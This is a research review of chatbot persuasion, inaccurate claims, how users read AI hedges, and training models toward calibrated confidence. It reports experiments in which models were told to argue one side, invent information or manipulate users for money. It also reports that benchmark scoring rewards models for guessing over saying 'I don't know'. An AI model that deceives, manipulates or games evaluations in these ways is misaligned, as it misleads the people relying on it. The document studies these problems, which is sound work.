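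Hackenburg and colleagues also picked out the 500 conversations whose settings predicted the most persuasion:

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change among people who had disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

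People in the second group therefore read six or seven inaccurate claims each, compared with about one in an average conversation. If each extra claim really added 0.3 points, together they would account for about five of the 6.5 extra points of persuasion.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the settings, inaccurate claims didn't increase persuasion once the analysis adjusted for the total number of claims. More likely, a model pushed to keep producing factual claims starts to include false ones.

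### Why the number of claims might matter

Instructions to use facts may also change a conversation in other ways, so the first set of experiments can't show that the number of claims caused the persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to showing this by slowing the AI down. The study compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several kinds of human persuader. These included elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues, researched them in advance, and later had about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

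The AI still moved opinions 4.1 points more than the coached debaters did. But it wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds before their coaching. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly that length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37 and was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limits reduced how much information the AI conveyed without changing its underlying knowledge.

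Listeners' ratings suggest that the content of the replies mattered most. The restriction lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, compared with about 7 points for how well they felt understood. Slower, shorter replies could also be less persuasive for other reasons, such as giving people more time to think of objections.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for the effect of extra claims, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener, or people may take its length as a sign that the case is strong. The third explanation is the peripheral route of the elaboration likelihood model.

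Listeners had little time to check what they read. Conversations in these experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims is about one every 23 seconds. Listeners were also poor at noticing errors. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

It is reasonable to treat a long list of reasons as a good sign when the speaker is impartial. But a model instructed to argue for one side can find 20 facts in favour of almost any policy, so the length of its list is weak evidence of the policy's merits. Users need to know the subject to think of facts the model left out.

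According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions that people form without much thought fade faster. If people had merely counted claims, the AI's effect should therefore have faded faster than the human persuaders'. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect, which counts against the claim-counting explanation, although the comparison is rough because so little of either effect remained.

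### Are less knowledgeable people easier to persuade?

The same experiments provide some support for the knowledge-gap account. Of the 14 listener characteristics the researchers tested, only initial opinion and knowledge of the issue significantly changed the AI's lead over human persuaders. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among people who knew more, so the AI kept most of its advantage with better-informed listeners. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how much more the AI persuaded one group than the other.

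In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for similar differences and found no reliable ones. They asked 1,523 Americans about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For some proposals, participants first had a three-minute conversation with a model. The model had hidden instructions either to argue for one side or just to stay on topic and behave naturally.

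Models instructed to argue for a side shifted people's answers by 10.6 percentage points more than the same models without those instructions. When the models behaved naturally, they had no detectable effect (−0.2 points). Knowing more than the user was therefore not enough to change the user's mind; the model also had to use its knowledge to argue for one side.

Before collecting data, the researchers listed several traits that might affect how easily people were persuaded, including the range of news they followed, their interest in politics, their familiarity with language models, their trust in them, and how neutral they thought the models were. None of the listed traits had a significant effect after correction for the number of tests.

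This is evidence against a large effect of perceived expertise, since people who trust language models more should be easier for the models to persuade. It is weaker evidence about actual knowledge, because the experiment did not test what participants knew, and someone can follow many news sources without knowing much about a particular tax proposal. The experiment could also have missed modest effects. In conversations where the model argued for a side, people with more interest in politics seemed to change their views less, and people who thought models were neutral seemed to change them more, as one might expect. But both patterns reversed when the model behaved naturally, and Aldahoul and colleagues treat them as noise.

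Party was the only trait that mattered. People changed their views less when the model argued against their party's position. The researchers had predicted no such difference and say the result needs replication.

A better test of the knowledge gap would randomly assign some people to read a balanced briefing on the issue before talking to the chatbot. The experiments so far have only measured what people already knew or how much news they followed, and both are correlated with education, age and interest in politics.

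### Does the AI's reputation matter?

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

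The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Messages with the AI label moved opinions about one point less than those with the human label, with an interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. People's prior knowledge of the policy didn't change this.

In Wang and Du's coin-counting experiment, by contrast, people gave much more weight to an "expert" adviser than to a "novice". There are two likely reasons for the difference. Both labels used by Gallegos and colleagues claimed expertise, so nobody thought they were reading a novice's opinion. Their participants could also read the arguments, whereas Wang and Du's saw only a number, and a label probably matters less when people have arguments to evaluate.

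Labels can still change how people rate a text. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that labels describing who wrote a comment biased people's judgments of it, even though the participants were very familiar with AI. But as Gallegos and colleagues point out, people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily predict whether it changes their minds.

Doubts about an AI's honesty have a clearer effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When they first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians,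 it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less.

People who saw the warning wrote more and argued more, which suggests they were not using it as a shortcut for dismissing the chatbot. The warning had a similar effect regardless of how much people said they knew about the topic or how much they trusted AI. It also made people less receptive to an AI's attempts to correct a mistake.

People could also judge an AI by its record, but only if they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about science, logic and probability. Participants discussed five questions with a model. On each of the earlier questions, the model had argued for either the right answer or the wrong one.

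| | Persuaded by a model that had always been right | Persuaded by a model that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a bad record did not make the model less persuasive. People who discuss immigration with a chatbot rarely get such feedback, so they have to judge its reliability by other things, such as its reputation or its performance on other subjects.

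### Are chatbots more persuasive than people?

If superior knowledge makes chatbots persuasive, they should usually be more persuasive than ordinary people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders on a quiz with ten two-choice questions. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for. Quiz takers did not know whether their persuader was a person or an AI.

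| Persuader argued for | Chose that answer with Claude | Chose that answer with a human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |

Claude's lead over human persuaders was largest when it argued for something false, so the lead didn't depend on guiding people to answers they couldn't find themselves. But when Claude argued for the right answer, it had little room to do better than humans, because people nearly always chose that answer anyway. The human persuaders also knew which answers were right, which removed one advantage a chatbot might have in ordinary use.

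Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues found no support for this in their 2026 political experiments. Their AI used fewer words of strong conviction than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such language did not reduce its advantage over them.

A meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. It combined the seven studies available by May 2025, which had 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

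The results of the 12 comparisons varied far more than chance would explain, so they don't show that models and people are equally persuasive in every setting. Five comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used single written messages, where a model's speed is less of an advantage. In an exploratory analysis, models did better against humans in conversations than in single messages, but the analysis fitted five factors to only 12 results and so could easily be misleading. The 2026 experiments are better evidence about current chatbots because they used newer models and real conversations. In those experiments, AI was more persuasive than every group of humans tested, including professional canvassers.

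### Learning how language models are trained

Teaching people about AI might make them harder to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a roughly 15-minute tutorial in which people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word of a text, imitate model answers, and choose the reply that would earn a higher reward. The control group watched a video about the history of AI.

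The 274 participants then talked to an AI that asked them to donate to Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no stated purpose, or steered them towards a particular hotel. People who did the tutorial had 42% lower odds of doing what the AI wanted (odds ratio 0.58, *p* = .045). If half of the control group had agreed, about 37% of the tutorial group would have.

The evidence is weak. Adjusted for the type of request, the odds ratio has an interval of 0.34 to 0.99. In the same example, the tutorial group's figure would be between 25% and just under 50%, so the benefit could be large or close to nothing. None of the requests was political, participants knew they would not lose real money, and the researchers tested them only once, soon after the tutorial.

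It's also unclear why the tutorial worked, if it did. It raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but these ratings did not predict who resisted persuasion. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The tutorial included examples of manipulation and emotional appeals, so it may have worked mainly as a warning about persuasion. A tutorial on sales tactics that never mentioned how models are trained might have worked just as well.

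The tutorial group was also less likely to agree to the charity's request and the hotel recommendation, both of which Fan and colleagues had classed as ethical. Among people who agreed to pay, the tutorial group offered more to the charity and less to the AI with no stated purpose. That could reflect better judgment, but the sums were hypothetical and few people in each group agreed to pay.

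## How users read a model's expressions of uncertainty

People who can't judge a chatbot's answer on its content can still go by how sure it sounds. Hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", help them only if the hedges appear mainly on wrong answers and readers believe hedged answers less. The evidence suggests that readers generally do believe them less, but that models often hedge correct answers or fail to hedge wrong ones.

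### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot ten questions about a renovation. The homeowner feels 90% sure of five answers, four of which are right, and 60% sure of the other five, two of which are right.

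The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

For the homeowner this is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.4|, or 0.15. Perfect calibration gives 0. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, the ECE alone doesn't show whether someone is overconfident or underconfident.

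The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

Pairing each of the homeowner's six right answers with each of the four wrong ones makes 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

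A homeowner who felt 60% sure of all ten answers would have an ECE of 0, because the chatbot got 60% right. But their AUC would be 0.5, and they would not know which answers to check.

### What readers learn from a model's explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. Each of the 301 American participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three models are now out of date.

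A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A to D and scaled them to add up to 1. For trivia questions, they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Participants did not see any of these probabilities.

In the first set of experiments, 122 people read explanations that the models had written without any instructions about confidence.

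| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached readers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has given an answer, it writes whatever text best fits that answer, so the explanation sounds confident even when the answer's probability was low. They also suggest that training on people's preferences rewards convincing explanations.

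Readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers spread them roughly evenly across levels of model confidence, so readers probably saw more low-confidence answers than these models usually gave, and had no way of knowing that. The models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. The selection is a problem for the calibration results, but it doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

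People who thought they knew a subject did no better. With GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups' calibration was almost identical.

### Matching hedges to the model's confidence

In the second set of experiments, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each explanation was long, short, or only a statement of the answer and the confidence. For all three models, the wording strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest with "I am not sure" and highest with "I am sure".

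Readers also had more confidence in GPT-3.5's long explanations (median 115 words) than in its short ones (median 34 words), and least in the bare statements, which were about nine words long. But the extra words didn't help them spot errors. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. The number of arguments similarly swayed Petty and Cacioppo's students.

In these experiments, the hedges were unrelated to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of linking them, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low internal probability. Readers' calibration and discrimination were both clearly better in this subset than with the original explanations.

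This was a simulation, and nobody in the study used a chatbot whose hedges consistently matched its confidence. The improvement was also nearly guaranteed. If readers lower their ratings when they see a hedge, and the hedges are on the answers most likely to be wrong, the ratings must track accuracy better. A live test could give better results if people learned that the hedges were reliable, or worse results if they got used to the hedges and stopped paying attention.

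### Why people's decisions did not improve

After rating each of the model's multiple-choice answers, participants chose their own. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. With matched hedges, they could better tell which of the model's answers were likely to be wrong, but their own answers were no more accurate.

The main reason is that users usually didn't know a better answer. When they rejected the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Picking at random from the other three options would have been right about 20% of the time, so they weren't just guessing. But with four options, a user has to know a fair amount to beat an answer that has a 39% chance of being right.

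A warning that an answer is doubtful is most useful to someone who can act on it, for example by looking the answer up, asking a specialist, or leaving the question blank. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had to choose one of four options using only what they knew and what the model had told them. But a patient who reads "I'm not sure this is a migraine" can call a doctor without knowing what else it might be.

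### How much each phrase matters

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people would rely on an answer that began with a particular phrase. The range was very wide:

| Phrase | Share of readers who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

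Small differences in this list mean little. Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 readers per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be only four readers. The difference between phrases that express doubt and phrases that express certainty is much too large to be chance.

Whether a hedge is in the first person may also matter. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers had first-person hedges like the one in the title, people agreed with it less and their own answers were more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had effects in the same direction, but these were weaker and not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence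 that the two kinds of hedge differ, since a significant effect and a non-significant one can be close in size.

The two phrases could plausibly affect readers differently, though. "I'm not sure" suggests that the adviser knows less than usual, so the reader has reason to give their own opinion relatively more weight. "It's not clear" suggests that the question is hard for everyone, including the reader, so there is little reason to change that weight.

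### Hedges in other languages

A common phrase carries less information than a rare one. Japanese speakers routinely soften statements with expressions like "I think" and "maybe", so a Japanese reader has reason to give them less weight. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested this with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 per language pair. Participants saw 30 hard geography questions in each language with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

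People relied more on replies in Japanese than in English, whether the wording was weak, moderate or strong. Because the same people answered in both languages, the difference can't come from Japanese speakers being more trusting. In French and German, people relied on replies with weak or moderate wording about as much as they did in English.

Rathi and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions in each language and express its confidence in words. They multiplied the share of its strongly worded answers that were wrong by the share of strongly worded replies that people relied on:

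| Language | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Reliance on strong wording | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

They call the product "overreliance risk" and conclude that it is about one and a half times as high in Japanese as in English. But this is the risk per strongly worded answer, and GPT-4o gave fewer of those in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak. The risk per question could be lower than the table suggests, or higher if you count the hedged answers that Japanese readers also accept. The two numbers being multiplied also come from different questions. The result still shows that a developer who tests hedges only on English speakers can't assume they will work for speakers of other languages.

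### Do newer models hedge in the right places?

The models in these studies, including GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models that Rathi and colleagues also tested, are out of date, so their error rates and hedging are weak evidence about current models. The findings about readers are more likely to last, because they concern how people respond to wording and length. Those responses could still change, since someone whose chatbot is nearly always right may learn to skip over its hedges.

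In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They didn't ask the models to state their confidence, but recorded any hedges in the answers. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56). The researchers asked for concise answers and kept reasoning to a minimum, which may have discouraged hedging.

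They also asked each question with a key detail removed. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions. They hedged only slightly more of these wrong answers (27%, compared with 22% for the complete questions), a difference that could be due to chance. Many participants in Bean and colleagues' symptom trial left out facts that mattered. If chatbots respond to patients in the same way, those patients will often get an answer that sounds as sure as it would have with all the facts.

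The usefulness of such loosely placed hedges depends on the model's accuracy and on what the user does next. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and hedges at the rates that Sadi and colleagues found. Out of 100 answers, it would hedge about ten right ones and two or three wrong ones. A user who set aside every hedged answer would lose about four right answers for each wrong one avoided, so they would do better only if they could get more than 80% of those questions right without the model. If the model were right 60% of the time and hedged at the same rates, that threshold would fall to 40%. These hedges could therefore help a user who looks up the answer, but they would hurt one who guesses.

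### When stated confidence is wrong

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave people misleading statements of confidence. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, saw advice on each from what they thought was an AI system, and could then revise their answers. The advice was scripted and was right on half the puzzles. A label described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident.

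The system's confidence label matched its advice on eight puzzles, where it was either highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. On seven, it was either highly confident and wrong or slightly confident and right. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched and by 2 points when it didn't.

The next table shows how people who disagreed with the advice responded to each label. A figure above 1 means the mistake was more common than the correct response.

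| Stated confidence | Wrongly keeping their own answer, relative to rightly switching | Wrongly switching, relative to rightly keeping their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 1.44 | 0.07 |
| Low | 5.96 | 0.14 |

When stated confidence was low, people mostly rejected good advice. This was the more serious mistake, because people in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles on their own, so most needed the advice.

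Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the confidence labels didn't fit, since they resisted correct advice more in those cases. But whenever the label on correct advice didn't fit, it was "slightly confident", so participants could have behaved this way just by believing the label. Everyone also saw the same label on the same puzzle, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles. That could explain why people resisted wrong advice best when the stated confidence was medium rather than low.

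In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) compared well-placed hedges with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty. They used recorded sessions in which a person described puzzle pieces to GPT-4.1, which picked out the pieces and placed them where the person couldn't see. The researchers showed 210 people parts of these conversations and asked whether they would accept each move or step in.

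With the model's original messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves and couldn't tell them from right ones (an AUC of 0.50). The researchers then rewrote the messages to describe the chosen piece precisely, and added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. With these messages, people accepted 36% of wrong moves and 74% of right ones. Some of the improvement came from the descriptions, which let people check the piece against what they had asked for.

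The researchers used the correct answers to place these hedges, which no real system could do. In another version, they put the same hedges wherever GPT-4.1 had reported being unsure which piece the person meant. Acceptance of right moves fell to 49%. On the moves in this study, the model's reported uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right from wrong, so the hedges were close to random, but people still believed them. Developers therefore have to train models to state their confidence accurately before making that confidence more visible.

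Some ways of displaying uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on individual words or parts of words with broader displays. The fine-grained marks made people agree with the AI more. Marks on the relations an answer described made people less sure of their final answers, but also less likely to click on links or search the web. Some people may treat a detailed display of uncertainty as a sign that somebody has already checked the answer.

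### What people infer when no confidence is stated

Most chatbot answers don't mention confidence. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on such plain statements even more than on ones that express certainty. This makes sense in ordinary conversation, where "I'm sure the capital is Tarawa" sounds less settled than "the capital is Tarawa" because it raises the possibility of doubt.

In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) studied what other cues people use to judge confidence. In the first of seven experiments, 113 participants watched a person and a robot choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident each seemed in every choice. The same statistical rules generated both sets of choices and response times, so the robot and the person performed equally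 well.

Participants rated choices as more confident when they were faster, correct, or made on easier images. These are sensible cues with people, who tend to slow down when they are unsure. But participants also rated the robot as more confident than the person, at 54 out of 100 on average versus 46, and speed affected their ratings of the robot about a quarter more than their ratings of the person.

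A chatbot's speed can depend on the length of its answer or how busy the company's servers are, and neither shows whether the answer is right. Models that reason before answering often take longer on harder problems, so a delay may now carry some information, but a fast answer can still be wrong. Quick replies might also help explain how the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments was more persuasive than people even though its language was no stronger.

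The AI also seemed more confident when the researchers called it a computer algorithm instead of a robot, and when the task was to pick which of two countries had more people. When the task was to name the emotion on a face, there was no significant difference. This fits the idea that people assume a machine is good at some tasks and not others, and read confidence into its behaviour accordingly.

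The last experiment tested that idea. Fifty-seven people watched two algorithms, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%, and learned after each choice whether it was correct. The researchers then made the two equally accurate and stopped giving feedback. Participants still thought the algorithm with the better record seemed more confident. Few experiments on AI advice have, like this one, varied an artificial adviser's perceived expertise while keeping its later behaviour the same.

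However, people don't always believe a model that seems confident, and they rely on its confidence much less when they have better evidence. In another of Colombatto and Fleming's experiments, people took an algorithm's advice more often than a person's. But when Poelitz and colleagues let people see where GPT-4.1 had put its pieces, people's estimate of the chance that it had chosen correctly fell from 78% to 54%, even though its messages seemed about as confident as before (83 out of 100, compared with 86).

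### Does a hedge cost an expert its influence?

If people expect an AI to be both capable and confident, a hedge from it should surprise them, and one theory predicts that this surprise would make the AI more persuasive. In 2010, Karmarkar and Tormala reported three experiments in which consumers read messages, such as a restaurant recommendation, from sources with more or less expertise. Experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty, and non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty. Karmarkar and Tormala proposed that people expect experts to be sure and non-experts to be unsure, and pay closer attention to a message when its source violates that expectation.

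This finding has not held up well. If it were true of chatbots, developers could add hedges without reducing a model's influence, but Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated the restaurant experiment with 1,018 people and found no sign of the reversal. Certainty made the expert more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.52, and the non-expert by 0.10, with an interval that included zero. The results better fitted the simpler theory that people are more persuaded by a confident source, whoever it is. They repeated only one of the three original experiments, but it was a direct test with a large sample.

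In experiments with AI, too, hedges and low stated confidence made people less likely to follow the advice, as studies by Kim and colleagues, Fregosi and colleagues, and Poelitz and colleagues found. None of these studies fully tests the 2010 theory, because none varied both the adviser's apparent expertise and its wording. A proper test would give people the same medical answer, with or without a hedge, and describe its source as either a specialist medical system or a general chatbot. The answer would also need to include some reasoning, since closer attention can't make a bare answer more convincing.

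A hedge therefore probably makes users somewhat less likely to accept the answer it is attached to. That is the intended effect when the answer is wrong, but it is a problem when the answer is right, as it was for the people who rejected good advice on Fregosi and colleagues' puzzles.

An adviser who expresses uncertainty may regain some of that influence later. In a 2007 study by Tenney and colleagues, people found a confident witness more credible until they learned that the witness had made a mistake. They then preferred a witness who had made the same mistake but had been unsure about it. A chatbot could benefit in the same way only if its users found out when it was wrong.

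## Training models to state their confidence accurately

When Poelitz and colleagues placed hedges wherever GPT-4.1 had reported being unsure, the hedges were no better than chance at marking its mistakes. To place hedges accurately, a developer needs a good measure of how likely each answer is to be right and a way to train the model to express that likelihood.

### Three sources of confidence

Suppose a chatbot answers that the Suez Canal opened in 1869. One measure of its confidence is the probability it assigned to "1869" as it wrote. Another is how often it answers 1869 when asked the same question ten times. A third is the confidence it states, either as a number ("80%") or as a hedge ("I'm fairly sure"). Most users see only the stated confidence, because companies often hide the probabilities and few people ask the same question ten times.

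The three measures can disagree because they measure different things. Token probabilities (a token is a word or part of a word) depend on the wording, so a model that splits probability between "1869" and "November 1869" can look unsure of a date it has right. They can also be too high in models that reason before answering, since the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it. Researchers can make agreement between repeated answers less sensitive to wording by grouping answers with the same meaning, but a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it all ten times.

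A model generates its stated confidence as text, which may not draw on the same information as its answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activations contain a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that stated confidence corresponds to a nearly unrelated direction (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction). Adjusting the activations so that the stated number matched the internal signal made calibration much better. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models (3 to 9 billion parameters) gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

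Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared all three sources on the same models in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* To turn hedges into numbers, they had people rate, from 0 to 100, how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, and trained a small model to predict the ratings. The table shows their results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on two sets of factual questions, the harder of which is SimpleQA. A perfect ECE is 0, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

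| Source of confidence | ECE, SimpleQA | AUC, SimpleQA | ECE, NQ-Open | AUC, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges in ordinary answers | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Hedges, when told to hedge if unsure | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Stated number | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Token probabilities | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On SimpleQA, the hedges in ordinary answers did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the model's numerical confidence ratings distinguished them fairly well. Ordinary answers left out much of this information, as they did for the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested. None of the measures was well calibrated on these questions, though agreement came closest.

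### How preference training affected calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a "base model". They then train it to behave as an assistant, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. In 2023, OpenAI published graphs of GPT-4's calibration before and after this second stage. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for the letters A to D closely matched how often each was right, but the match was worse after the second stage.

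Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why base models tend to be calibrated. Next-token training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that, on one kind of two-choice question, a model gives 90% probability to answers that are right 70% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.76, and lowering the 90% to 70% would cut this to 0.61. Training tends to make simple improvements like this. The second stage of training uses different rewards, so it does not push the model towards calibration in the same way.

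Preference training doesn't necessarily destroy all the information about confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that the stated confidence of preference-trained models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. The stated confidence was still too high when researchers simply asked for it.

A calibrated base model can also be wrong most of the time. If it has no information about somebody's birthday, it can give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, which is perfectly calibrated, and then state one of those dates as fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that later training reduces such inventions but worsens calibration. Calibration here refers to the probabilities the model gives to text. A model that answers the birthday question with "I don't know" no longer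 matches the text it learned from, but the confidence it expresses to the user is more accurate.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep inventing facts partly because developers grade them on tests that score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and the other two score 0, a guess with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

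They propose subtracting points for errors and telling the model how many. Choose a confidence threshold *t*, and let a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats a score of 0 only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3, and 0.9 means 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.)

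Kalai and colleagues published a final version of the work in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested four models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, with and without a safeguard that had the model answer twice, compare the answers, and abstain if they disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with the safeguard | Score when the prompt set *t* at 0.5, without and with the safeguard |
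|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, and all four scored higher with it when errors were penalized. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for every model.

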